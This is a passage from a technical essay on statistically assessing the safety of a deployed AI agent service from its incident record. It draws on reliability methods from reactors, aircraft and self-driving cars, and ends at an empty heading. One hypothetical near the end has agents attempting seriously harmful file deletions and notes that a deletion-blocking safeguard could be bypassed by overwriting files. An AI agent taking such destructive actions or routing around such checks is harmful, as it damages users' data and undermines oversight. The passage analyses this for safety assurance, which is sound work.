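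The spread of the prior therefore has to be justified too, because neither the prior mean nor the amount of credited exposure determines the window on its own. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) sets the spread explicitly, by taking a mean μ and a variance σ² from relevant experience and computing b = μ/σ² and a = μb. In one of its illustrations, the mean is half the target and the variance is 0.1, in units where the target is 1. For the agent service, this gives a = 2.5, b = 5 million hours and a window of 54 days. If the mean equals the target and the variance stays at 0.1, then a = 10, b = 10 million hours and the window is 571 days.

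Morton and colleagues counted how many combinations of test length and incident count would give 95% certainty that the rate is below the target, with and without a prior. A prior mean of half the target made more combinations sufficient when the variance was small. A mean equal to the target made fewer sufficient at every variance they tried. A mean of 90% of the target helped when the variance was small but increased the testing needed when it was moderate, because a moderate variance leaves a lot of probability just above the target.

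Morton and colleagues use a different baseline from the table, which is why they find that a prior with a mean equal to the target lengthens the test, even though every window in the table is shorter than 300 days. Without a prior, they in effect start from a = 0 and b = 0 and consider only records with at least one incident. A service with one incident then needs 3.0 million hours. With the three priors in the table it would need 3.41, 3.74 and 4.30 million hours, so all three lengthen the test.

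### The Los Alamos procedure

Few engineers can readily give the shape of a probability distribution that matches their beliefs about a failure rate. In their work on components of reactor safety systems at Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, Waller and Martz asked for two failure rates instead. The true rate should have a 5% chance of being below the lower one and a 5% chance of being above the higher one.

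The ratio of the two rates determines a, because changing b rescales the whole distribution without changing the ratio. The lower rate then determines b. The engineer also chooses the rate to be demonstrated and how probable it must be, after a passed test, that this rate has been met. The report calls this probability the posterior assurance. The planning formula gives the test length in unit-hours, so ten components tested for 100 hours count as 1,000. Passing requires zero failures. The procedure required only printed charts, tables and a pocket calculator.

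One of their examples is an electric clutch. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American risk assessment from 1975, supplied the two limits, 0.1 and 10 failures per million hours. A ratio of 100 gives a = 0.84, and the lower limit gives b = 267,200 hours. The rate to be demonstrated was 5 per million hours, five times the figure from operating experience, with 90% assurance. For this shape and assurance g is 2.02, so

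T = 2.02/0.000005 − 267,200 ≈ 136,500 unit-hours

A hundred clutches could complete the test in 57 days. Without a prior, 90% confidence would take about 460,500 unit-hours.

Much of the reduction in test time comes from the prior, which already gives a 79% probability that the clutch meets the requirement. A failure-free test only has to raise that probability to 90%. The shorter test is riskier if the prior is wrong. A clutch that fails 10 times per million hours, twice the permitted rate, would pass it about one time in four, compared with one time in a hundred for the 460,500-hour test.

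Another example, for an unnamed component, shows how far a prior can replace testing. The engineer wants 70% assurance that the failure rate is at most 2 per million hours and gives limits of 0.085 and 4.8 per million. Waller and Martz calculate b as 603,440 hours, round it to 600,000, and get a test of 1,987 hours. Without the rounding, the formula gives about minus 1,450 hours, which means no test is necessary. The claim that the component meets its target therefore rests almost entirely on the engineer's prior opinion, since rounding b by 0.6% determines whether any test is needed.

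Waller and Martz reject test length as a basis for choosing between Bayesian and classical tests. They think a prior is justified because components' failure rates truly vary between plants, environments and maintenance crews. This argument is convincing for clutches, because an engineer can imagine drawing one from a large population and could in principle measure how much they vary. A newly released agent service is a single object with few comparable services, so its prior describes somebody's belief, which other people need not share.

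### Where a prior for an AI system could come from

For self-driving cars, Morton and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simulation, similar systems that have already been tested, and the system's own record of more frequent events. They add that any serious user must be able to justify the prior.

Tests before release are the most direct source for the prior. Suppose the company behind the example service has run 2 million agent-hours in simulation without a serious incident. If the assessor starts from the Jeffreys prior and counts every simulated hour as a real one, b is 2 million and the window is slightly negative, so the company could claim 95% confidence before serving any customers. If each simulated hour counts as half a real hour, the window is 92 days; if it counts as a tenth, the window is 172 days. The result depends heavily on this discount, which in turn depends on how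 closely the simulated tasks resemble what customers will ask for, and simulation alone can't establish that.

If one incident had occurred during those tests, an assessor giving full credit would add 1 to a and 2 million hours to b, and the window would be 191 days. Partial credit discounts the incident as well as the hours, so the window would be 200 days at half credit and 196 days at a tenth. The discount then hardly matters, because the incident cancels nearly all the benefit of the credited hours.

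In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) apply the same idea to an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a safeguard is supposed to switch the network off when it can no longer be trusted. In their illustrative numbers, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives a prior mean of 75%. Because each test is a success or a failure, they use a beta distribution, the counterpart of the gamma for probabilities, and again update it by adding counts. The safeguard then works in only 6 of 10 cases in service, and the estimate drops to 71%.

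The estimate drops so little because the flight tests count for more than three times as much as the operating data. But in this example the operator had relaxed the safeguard after deployment to tolerate larger position errors before acting. The 32 tests therefore describe a stricter version than the one in service, and they keep the estimate from dropping further. Denney and Pai's method requires the developer to argue, before deployment, that testing represents actual operation. That is hard to do for an AI agent, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

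The value of a record from an earlier model similarly depends on what the developer has changed. Similar services can also supply a prior if there are enough of them to show how much their incident rates vary. Waller and Martz cite a study by Schafer in which a gamma distribution fitted the data adequately for 29 of 32 types of equipment. Nobody has shown such a fit for AI services. If most services are poor and a few are good, as in the earlier example of 1,000 services with rates of 12 or 1 per million hours, the rates form two clusters, which a gamma distribution cannot match because it has at most one peak. The services with published records may also be better than the rest.

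More frequent events provide plenty of data, but the assessor needs a ratio to convert their rate into a rate of serious incidents. In the road data that Morton and colleagues quote, disengagements are about 17,000 times as common per kilometre as deaths are with human drivers. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, the prior mean is too, and the large amount of data on the frequent events can make the prior look much more certain than it is.

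### When the prior is wrong

The most serious objection to this method is that a clean record cannot correct an overoptimistic prior. A clean window adds T to b and leaves a unchanged. Whatever the prior, this makes lower rates more probable relative to higher ones. An assessor who starts out overconfident therefore becomes more confident with every clean day and cannot detect the mistake from the record.

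Incidents could reveal that the prior is too optimistic, but this may take a long time. Suppose an assessor uses a = 1 and b = 20 million agent-hours, which gives a prior mean of one-twentieth of the target. If the service actually has incidents at twice the target rate, or one every 50 days on average, the assessor would see 22 serious incidents over three years before the calculated probability of meeting the target fell below 95%. In practice, someone would use common sense and throw out the prior long before then, but the formula has no step for doing so.

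Waller and Martz respond with sensitivity analysis, which their procedure requires. Before settling on a plan, the engineer repeats the calculation with different probabilities beyond the limits. If the clutch's two limits had 10% of the probability beyond each instead of 5%, the test would have to last about 150,000 unit-hours instead of 136,500. If they had 2.5% beyond each, 107,000 would be enough. The original plan would still give about 89% assurance in the 10% case, so this particular error does little harm.

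For the example service with its 2 million simulated hours, the same exercise gives windows from zero to 192 days, depending on how much credit the simulation deserves. If the regulator and the company both accept the Jeffreys prior, the simulation matters only for a decision before day 192, because a company that waits until then needs no credit for it. If the regulator insists on a flat prior, the date moves to day 300.

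Sensitivity analysis covers only the priors that someone thinks to try. Waller and Martz vary the tails but keep the gamma shape, although the Reactor Safety Study had used log-normal distributions for the same components. Before any testing, a log-normal prior with the same two limits for the clutch would give an 87% probability that it meets the requirement, compared with 79% for the gamma. An engineer who had specified only those limits would have no reason to prefer either figure. When an assessor can defend one or two features of a prior but not its full shape, conservative Bayesian inference is a stricter check, because it takes the worst case over every prior with those features.

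## Waiting times and the chance of passing

The windows calculated so far limit the chance of approving a service that misses its target, but not the chance of rejecting one that meets it. Engineers call the first chance the consumer's risk and the second the producer's risk, terms used by Wilson and Farrow (2019) in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*. Requiring 300 clean days limits the consumer's risk to 5%, but the producer's risk can be far higher, even for a very safe service.

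### When the rate is known

The waiting time W until the next incident is longer than t whenever the next t hours contain no incident. When the rate λ is known, the formula for a clean window therefore gives

P(W > t) = exp(−λt)

The waiting time until an incident follows an exponential distribution. Its mean is 1/λ, but half of all waits are shorter than 0.69/λ, and one in twenty is longer than 3.0/λ. For the example service running exactly at the target, the mean wait is 100 days and the median is 69. The distribution is also memoryless, which means that the chance of an incident does not depend on how long the service has already run without one. After 299 clean days, the same service still has a 1% chance of an incident the next day. The clean days give an assessor evidence about the rate without changing it.

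A service whose incident rate is one tenth of the target has a probability of exp(−0.3), or 74%, of completing the 300-day window without an incident, so it fails about one time in four. A service at half the target rate passes only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the expected number of incidents in the window must be at most 0.105, which requires a rate of about 1/28 of the target.

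### When the rate is uncertain

A company rarely knows its service's rate, so it has to average over the rates it considers possible. After a clean window of length T, the gamma distribution for the rate has shape a and exposure b + T. The chance of s more clean hours is the average of exp(−λs) over that distribution:

P(clean for s more) = [(b+T)^a / Γ(a)] × ∫ λ^(a−1) exp(−(b+T+s)λ) dλ

The integral runs over all rates from zero upwards and equals Γ(a)/(b+T+s)^a, so

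P(clean for s more) = ((b+T)/(b+T+s))^a

Waiting times that follow this formula have a Lomax distribution. Setting T to zero gives the chance, calculated before the window opens, that the service will pass. With a = 1 and b = 1 million agent-hours, the required window was 2.0 million hours, so the chance of passing is 1/(1+2), or one third. If the service passes, the chance that the next 3 million hours are also clean is 3/(3+3), or one half.

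The same calculation for all three of the earlier priors with a mean equal to the target gives:

| Prior | Window, in days | Chance of passing | Chance, after passing, that the next 300 days are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 million | 142 | 51% | 62% |
| a = 1, b = 1 million | 200 | 33% | 50% |
| a = 2, b = 2 million | 274 | 18% | 38% |

So a company that expects its service to be about as safe as required should usually expect to fail.

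Lomax waiting times have a longer tail than exponential ones because the true rate may be close to zero. For a = 1, the tail is long enough to make the mean waiting time infinite, so the median, b + T, is a better summary. After the 200-day window, the median is 3 million hours.

Replacing the whole distribution of the rate with a single estimate gives wrong predictions. The mean rate after that 300-day window is one incident per 3 million hours, and treating it as the true rate would put the chance of another 300 clean days at 37% instead of 50%. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed record most probable, is zero after any clean window and would put the chance at 100%. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) reject using a single estimate this way for safety-critical systems because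 it leaves out the uncertainty about the estimate.

### After a service has passed

In the middle row of the table, the assessor is 95% sure that the service meets its target, but there is an even chance of a serious incident in the next 300 days. Both can be true because a service whose incident rate is a third of the target still has a serious incident every 300 days on average.

Growth makes that incident likely to happen sooner. Suppose the company expands from fifty customers to five thousand, with the same usage per customer. The service will log 3 million agent-hours in three days. The chance of a serious incident is 50% in the first three days and 91% in the first month. Even a service with an incident rate one tenth of the target would average three incidents a month at that size. A regulator who approved the expansion would therefore learn little from an incident in the first week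 about whether the approval was a mistake.

Littlewood and Wright, who worked at City University in London, argue that a requirement should state a probability of no failures over a given future period, rather than a bound on the failure rate. They had in mind the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Its users want to know whether it will work for a period such as the next year. Having 99% confidence in a bound doesn't tell them this, because it leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher by an unspecified amount.

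With a flat prior, if a system has a clean record of length T, the probability that the next period of length s is also clean is T/(T+s). This probability reaches 95% when T is 19 times s. The 300-day record therefore gives 95% confidence that only about the next 16 days will be clean, and the same confidence in a clean 30-day month would require a 570-day record. With the Jeffreys prior, 278 days would be enough for that month.

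That difference is wider than the gap between 300 and 192 days for the bound. In *Bayesian reliability demonstration for failure-free periods*, Coolen, Coolen-Schrinjer and Rahrouh (2004) studied this kind of requirement for tests with no failures and warned that the results are very sensitive to the prior. They also found that a fixed number of future tasks requires more testing than a random number, so a company unsure of its future workload can plan cautiously by assuming a fixed number.

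A developer can also use such predictions to limit each step of a release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a method for self-driving cars that ties each stage of deployment to a cautious lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead. If the agent company used the flat prior and wanted 95% confidence at every stage, each stage could add about 5% to its record. Doubling the record would take 14 stages, and the chance of completing them all without an incident would be about one half, the same as if the company doubled the record in a single step. Stages still help because the company can stop after the first incident, before a much larger service has several.

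### Laplace's rule without trials

The flat-prior prediction is closely related to Laplace's rule of succession, a much older formula that puts the probability of an event in the next trial at (S+1)/(n+2) after S events in n trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research organisation Epoch, point out that when the rule is applied to a period of time, the answer depends on how the period is divided into trials. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for a decade, and two seismologists estimate the chance that the next decade will also be quiet. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The answer gets closer to one half as the trials get shorter.

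Sevilla and Erdil avoid the choice of trial by using a Poisson process and a prior density proportional to 1/λ, which has the same form in any unit of time. Since this prior gives no usable answer after a clean record, they add one "virtual" event. For S events in a fixed period T, the chance of no event in a further period t is then

(1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

When S = 0, this is T/(T+t), the same as the flat-prior formula. So a service that has run for any time T without a serious incident has a 50% chance of running for another T without one.

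The virtual event can affect the answer a lot when there are few real events. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will go 7.5 years without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, from a record of about 12 years that starts with one such earthquake and contains two more. They don't count the first earthquake, because a record chosen to start with an earthquake is certain to contain it. The 1/λ prior then gives a chance of (12/19.5)², or 38%. Adding the virtual event, as their general rule does, would lower this to (12/19.5)³, or 23%.

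They warn that the rule performs poorly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash by June 2026, and needed 5.0 million more for the upper bound to fall to the human rate. Laplace's rule gives them a 63% chance of driving those miles without a serious crash. Waymo's average rate across all five areas, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, gives a 95% chance. An assessor who ignored the other cities would be much too pessimistic, unless Atlanta's roads are unusually dangerous for these cars. The Atlanta crash of October 2026 may have ended the crash-free record, but one crash can't show which forecast was better.

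### Plans that allow incidents

An assessor can reduce the producer's risk without raising the consumer's risk by allowing a few incidents over a longer window. If the plan allows r incidents, the window must be long enough that a service exactly at the target has only a 5% chance of r or fewer. Writing m for λ0T, the number of incidents expected at the target rate, the condition is

exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^r/r!) = 0.05

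NIST, the US standards agency, lists the solutions in its guide to assessing product reliability. For the example service they give these plans:

| Incidents allowed | m | Days | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target | Chance of passing at half the target | Times below the target for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 | 74% | 22% | 28 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474 | 92% | 31% | 9 |
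| 2 | 6.30 | 630 | 97% | 39% | 6 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 775 | 99% | 46% | 4 |

Allowing one incident adds 174 days to the test and cuts the chance of failing from 26% to 8% for a service whose incident rate is a tenth of the target. Allowing a second adds another 156 days and lowers that chance by much less, so a company confident that its rate is very low has little reason to allow more than one.

Bad services are also less likely to pass the longer plans. A service with twice the target incident rate passes the 300-day plan about once in 400 attempts and the 775-day plan about once in 7,000. A regulator who wants to be strict and so requires zero incidents is therefore choosing the plan that such a service is most likely to pass.

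NIST recommends allowing as many failures as the available test time permits. In its example, a factory has about 1,300 hours to decide with 80% confidence whether a new tool averages at least 400 hours between failures. A test that allows no failures would take 644 hours, but NIST chooses one of about 1,200 hours that allows one failure. A tool that averages 800 hours between failures, twice the requirement, would pass the shorter test 45% of the time and the longer one 56% of the time.

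A company choosing between such plans doesn't know which column of the table applies to its service. Wilson and Farrow recommend planning by *assurance*, which is the probability of passing averaged over the producer's prior. Suppose the company's prior has a = 1 and b = 10 million agent-hours, so its mean is one tenth of the target. The assurance is then 77% for the plan that allows no incidents, 90% with one allowed, 94% with two and 96% with three.

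The company's optimism affects only its choice of plan, because Wilson and Farrow let the assessor judge the result with a different prior. One option is a sceptical prior, which, before any testing, gives a product only a small chance, such as 5%, of meeting its target. That chance alone doesn't determine the window. A gamma prior with a = 1 that gives the service a 5% chance requires 294 clean days, slightly fewer than the confidence calculation requires. With a = 10 and the same 5%, the window is 1,028 days. The sceptic with a = 1 mostly expects very high rates, which a clean record soon rules out, while the sceptic with a = 10 expects the service to miss the target by a smaller margin. The company's assurance is 77% for the 294-day window and 49% for the 1,028-day one, so it should find out which prior the assessor will use before committing to a test.

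### Restarting or extending the window

If the plan allows no incidents and one occurs, the assessor has to decide what the company must do next. Littlewood and Wright faced this question when a utility offered to show, with 99% confidence, that a reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. That takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software had failed, the regulator would have insisted on a repair and then counted only the successful demands after the repair.

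Requiring the same test again is less strict than it seems, because the assessor discards the incident along with the company's earlier clean running. A service that hasn't improved can then pass if it happens to run long enough without an incident. A service whose incident rate is exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it passes within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Most attempts end early, so they last 95 days on average, and ten of them take about two and a half years.

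Restarting most helps services whose incident rates are near the target. A service with a rate 20% above the target has a 24% chance of passing within ten attempts, while one with twice the target rate has a 2.5% chance.

Littlewood and Wright would keep the whole record and extend it. With a flat prior, the total time required depends only on the number of incidents, and the table of plans lists the totals at 95%. If the first incident occurs on day 50, the service needs 424 more clean days to reach 474, which is a harder test than the original 300 days. If it occurs on day 250, the service needs only 224 more. If it occurs at about day 175, the service needs about 300 more, the same as in the original test.

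They were uneasy that a late failure should earn a shorter second test, and found that their predictive requirement prevents this. For the example service, suppose the requirement is an even chance that the next 300 days are clean, which also takes 300 clean days at the start. The totals then compare as follows:

| Incidents so far | Total days for 95% confidence in the target | Total days for an even chance of 300 clean days |
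|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 474 | 724 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,154 |
| 3 | 775 | 1,586 |

Under the predictive requirement, even a service that has its incident on day 299 must then run for 425 more days without another. Littlewood and Wright prove that each new test is always longer than the one before, and they prefer this rule for safety-critical systems. The rule fits the question that users care about, but it can greatly delay good services. A service whose incident rate is a tenth of the target has a 26% chance of an incident in the first 300 days, and each incident would then add more than a year of testing.

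Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for repairs because the little evidence available suggested that some software faults cause failures orders of magnitude more often than others, so removing one fault may barely reduce the failure rate. They concede that a repair could also introduce a worse fault, which neither rule allows for. This gap is serious for AI agents, because retraining a model to stop one kind of incident can change its behaviour elsewhere.

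### Looking at the record early

Extending the window raises the chance that a service passes without being below the target, which the totals don't show. If the assessor extends the window to 474 days after one incident, a service exactly at the target gets a second opportunity to pass, and its total chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. With extensions for a second and a third incident, it rises to 9.4% and 10.8%. With unlimited extensions, the service would be certain to pass eventually, though it might take an extremely long time. Frequentists therefore object to choosing the length of a test after looking at its results, unless the plan allowed for this from the start.

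A Bayesian assessor does not need this correction, because the gamma update uses only the number of incidents and the total exposure. The probability of meeting the target is therefore the same however often the assessor checked. If the incident rates of many services followed the prior distribution, and each service were approved once its probability of meeting the target reached 95%, at least 95% of the approved services would meet the target, even with daily checks.

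The frequentist figure applies to a service exactly at the target, whereas the Bayesian figure applies to a whole population of services. The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior matching that population. If the prior is too optimistic, more looks at the data mean more chances to approve a bad service.

An assessor who wants to keep the frequentist guarantee can decide in advance how to split the 5% between checks. Under one such plan, the example service passes after 369 days without an incident, or after 499 days with one incident if that incident fell in the first 369. A service at the target rate has a 2.5% chance of passing at each point, so the total stays at 5%. A service with a tenth of the target rate has a 92% chance of passing, the same as under the fixed 474-day plan, and a 69% chance of passing on day 369, more than three months sooner.

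### Whether to keep running after a bad start

A company that has already had several incidents may do better to stop than to extend the window again. Morton and colleagues model this as a decision that a manufacturer makes every quarter. The manufacturer chooses how many more tests to run, based on how many it has run so far and how many incidents they produced. It receives a reward when the probability of meeting the target reaches the required level, and incurs a penalty for each incident. Morton and colleagues work backwards from the final quarter to find the best choice for every possible record.

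For a manufacturer that cares only about the current quarter, they advise against further testing once the observed incident rate is above the target. At 95% certainty, testing would be worthwhile only if approval were worth at least 1,800 times the cost of an incident. That minimum is 350 times at 90% certainty and 25,200 times at 99%.

These ratios look too high. Morton and colleagues assume that the system has one constant, unknown rate, but their formula for future incidents in effect draws a new rate for every test, so it understates the chance of a long run without incidents. With a = 1 and b = 1, their formula gives a 25% chance of two clean tests, while the Lomax calculation gives 33%.

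The error grows over longer runs. Suppose each million agent-hours counts as one test and the service has had three incidents in 2 million hours. It passes at 95% if it runs for another 6 million hours with at most one more incident. Their formula puts the chance of this at 0.5%, but it is 5% if all the tests share one unknown rate. The company should expect nine more incidents during those hours, so continuing is worthwhile if the benefit of approval outweighs the harm of 177 incidents. That trade is still indefensible if the incidents are deaths, but a company might reasonably accept it for mild ones.

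Looking several quarters ahead makes testing worthwhile in more cases. A manufacturer may expect its engineers to improve the system, or have simulation results that suggest the early incidents were bad luck. In one set of calculations, manufacturers that valued later rewards as highly as immediate ones tested in 13% of the possible situations, compared with 9% for those that halved the value of a reward for each quarter of delay. The more patient manufacturers ran fewer tests at a time. In a final quarter with a high reward for approval, manufacturers tested most when the observed incident rate was low and the record was still short.

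The manufacturer in this model weighs incidents by its own costs. The people an agent service harms may consider the same incidents much more costly, and a regulator can narrow that gap with fines or by capping the number of agent-hours the company may run before approval. The model also leaves out the cost of testing. For a deployed service, that cost may be negative because customers pay for the hours in which the company collects evidence. This gives the company another reason to continue after a bad start.

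## When only part of a prior can be defended

A gamma prior assigns a probability to every possible incident rate, and few assessors know enough to justify all of those probabilities. An assessor of the example service might have good grounds for being 90% sure that the rate is below a hundredth of the target, but none for saying how the other 10% is spread. If the assessor uses a gamma prior, the shape of its curve determines that spread. With a = 1, a prior that puts 90% of its probability below a hundredth of the target leaves a chance of only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ that the service misses the target. The service would therefore pass before running for an hour, even though the assessor never claimed to be that sure.

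Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the prior beliefs that the assessor can defend. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with those beliefs. The method updates all of them on the operating record and reports the lowest resulting probability that the system meets the target. Researchers at City, University of London developed much of the method for conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems.

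### Where the worst case puts its probability

Suppose the assessor says only that the rate is at or below ε with probability θ, where ε is lower than the target λ0. After a time T without serious incidents, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability at each rate λ by exp(−λT). The probability that the system meets its target is then the sum of these products for rates at or below λ0, divided by the sum for all rates.

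To make this as low as possible, imagine an opponent who may arrange the prior freely within the assessor's statement. The opponent must place a probability of θ somewhere between zero and ε. It counts in the service's favour wherever it lies, but a clean record supports it least at ε, so all of it goes there. The remaining 1 − θ must lie above ε. Up to λ0 it would still help the service, so the opponent moves it past λ0, but only just, because the lowest of the failing rates is the one most likely to produce a clean record by luck. The result is a prior with two points:

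P(rate meets target) = θ exp(−εT) / [θ exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) exp(−λ0T)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for T gives

T = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (λ0 − ε)

For θ = 0.9 and ε at a hundredth of the target, T is 0.747/0.99, or 0.755 million agent-hours. The example service needs these windows, in days:

| Prior probability θ | ε is a hundredth of the target | ε is half the target | ε is 90% of the target |
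|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 149 | 747 |
| 50% | 297 | 589 | 2,944 |
| 10% | 519 | 1,028 | 5,142 |

An assessor who gives the service even odds of being a hundred times better than required needs a window of about 300 days, roughly the same as in the confidence calculation. An assessor who is confident only that the service is slightly better than required needs a much longer one. If ε equals the target, the two points lie side by side, and the assessor cannot tell them apart from a clean record of any length. So an assessor who can say only that they are 90% sure the service meets the target will still be 90% sure after ten years without an incident.

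### Conservative mileage for self-driving cars

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general version of this result, which also covers records with incidents, and applied it to RAND's question about deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the work.

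Their imagined company aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, or about 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before any road testing, it is 90% sure of having achieved this. It also accepts that no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. To be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the company then needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If it is only 10% sure before testing that it has met its goal, it needs 476 million. The comparison with RAND is loose, since its 95% is a confidence level and the company's is a probability, but regulators could use either as a pass mark.

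The argument depends on whether anyone can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults, and reducing it somewhat. The goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers is demanding, because no car can meet it if other drivers keep running into it. Waymo's fleet had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet that met the goal would have had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of two or more over that distance.

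An incident also changes the worst-case prior. After a death, that prior puts its 90% at the lowest possible rate, where a death is next to impossible, so the death is strong evidence for the rates that hold the other 10%. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles with one death on record, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 3.9 billion miles are needed, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. With Waymo's two fatal crashes and the human death rate as the target, their formula gives about 3.0 billion miles, while the confidence bound gives 580 million.

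The assumed minimum of one death per 10¹⁵ miles hardly matters while there have been no deaths, but it largely determines the required mileage after one. With the human rate as the target, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. If the company had assumed a minimum of one death per 100 billion miles, the requirement would have risen to about 710 million. An assessor who chooses the minimum casually because it makes no difference at the start could regret it after a death.

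### Cautious priors that turn out optimistic

Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. Using the worst-case prior for one quantity to compute a different one gives an answer that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

The worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another. In the example service, let θ = 0.9 and ε be a hundredth of the target. The prior that gives the highest expected incident rate after 30 clean days puts the doubtful 10% at about 3.5 times the target. If the assessor reuses this prior to find the probability that the service meets its target, the result is 96%, and the service passes. The correct worst case for that question puts the 10% just above the target and gives 92%, so the service fails. The higher rate gives the more favourable result because 30 clean days are much stronger evidence against it than against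 a rate just above the target.

The same mistake is possible in the other direction. After 300 clean days, the prior that puts the 10% just above the target gives an expected rate of 1.6% of the target. The true worst case is 2.3%, which comes from putting the 10% at about a third of the target. A system running at a third of the target meets it but still has incidents.

### The probability that a system never fails

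An assessor can also state a probability that the incident rate is exactly zero. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) defines a perfect system as one that will not fail however long it operates. Here, that means a system that will never cause a serious incident of the defined kind, though it may have other faults.

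They argue that a claim of perfection can be easier to believe than a claim of a tiny failure rate. Anyone who claims a tiny rate concedes that the software probably has faults, and then has to explain why those faults almost never cause failures. A claim of perfection can rest on a design simple enough for its makers to have got it right. It also covers the system's whole lifetime. To be 99% sure that a system will handle 100 demands without failing, an assessor needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand, and for 10,000 demands about 1 in a million, whereas a 99% probability of perfection is enough for any number of demands.

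Perfection makes clean operation more informative because a clean record is certain if the rate is zero. Every clean day counts against all the other rates and never against this one. For the 95% claim about the target, the gain over a rate of a hundredth of the target is negligible, since the window stays at about 75 days. The gain is in forecasts. If the system is perfect with probability θ and otherwise has some rate q, the chance that s more hours will be clean after T clean hours is

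[θ + (1 − θ) exp(−q(T + s))] / [θ + (1 − θ) exp(−qT)]

The worst q is an intermediate one, because a high rate would probably have caused an incident already and a low one is unlikely to cause an incident in the next s hours. When s equals T, the probability of no incident in the next s hours is at least 2√θ/(1 + √θ). This lower bound is 97% if the probability of perfection, θ, is 90%, and 83% if θ is 50%. If θ is only 10%, the bound is about 48%, close to the 50% that the flat prior gives.

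For much longer periods, the forecast falls back towards θ. Even a very long clean record can't raise the worst-case probability that the system is perfect, because an imperfect system may have an incident rate too low to show up in the record.

### Whether a learned system can be perfect

This belief is hard to defend for a trained model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* assumes the opposite, that a learned classifier always has some minimum error rate, and gives three reasons. A classifier only approximates an unknown function from finite training data, its sensors are limited, and an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets found persistent errors in even the best of them. An agent built on a large language model is also too complex for its makers to have got the design right.

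The belief is more plausible for a simple safeguard around the model. Zhao and colleagues base their 90% on subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. For systems with two independent channels, they use Littlewood and Rushby's result that the probability of both failing on a demand is at most the failure probability of the complex channel times the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

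Suppose that agents in the example service attempt a seriously harmful deletion 20 times per million hours, and that a short program which blocks deletions without a backup has a 5% chance of being imperfect. The expected incident rate is then at most one per million hours, which is the target. That figure averages over a 95% chance that no such incident ever happens and a 5% chance that up to 20 happen per million hours.

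Even this needs evidence that the safeguard covers every route to the harm. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, notes that the safety monitors in today's self-driving cars are far from perfect. In the example service, a program that checks deletions would not stop an agent from overwriting the same files. I would accept a high probability of perfection for a few narrow kinds of incident that a small, checkable program can rule out, but not for serious incidents as a whole.

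### Releasing in stages

Confidence bootstrapping uses these forecasts. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes its use for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might supply only a thousand. A test record that short cannot support a claim about the whole life of an aircraft type. But at certification the authorities need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, their flights add to the evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

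How fast the fleet may grow depends on the prior. If the agent company wants at least a 95% chance that each stage will be clean, each stage can add about 5% to the record under the flat prior. With a 50% prior probability of perfection, each stage can add about 20%, even in the worst case. With a 90% prior probability of perfection, each stage can be about 3.1 times as long as the whole previous record. In the 90% case, the company could start from 300,000 clean agent-hours and plan stages of 0.94 million, 3.9 million and 16 million hours.

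The company needs another source for the first 300,000 hours, because with no record the worst-case forecast is only 90%. The 95% also applies to each stage separately. Over the whole series, the chance of an incident can be as high as 10%, and an incident does the most harm in the late stages, when the service has the most customers. If the company changes the model between stages, the earlier record loses some of its value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), clean operation before a change raises confidence only up to a ceiling set by the prior beliefs.

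One incident of the relevant kind shows that the system is not perfect. The assessor then has no stated belief about how bad the imperfect system might be, so the worst-case forecast cannot support any further stage of the release. A company that plans its release this way should therefore agree with its assessor beforehand on a second belief, about the incident rate of an imperfect system.

### The black-box objection

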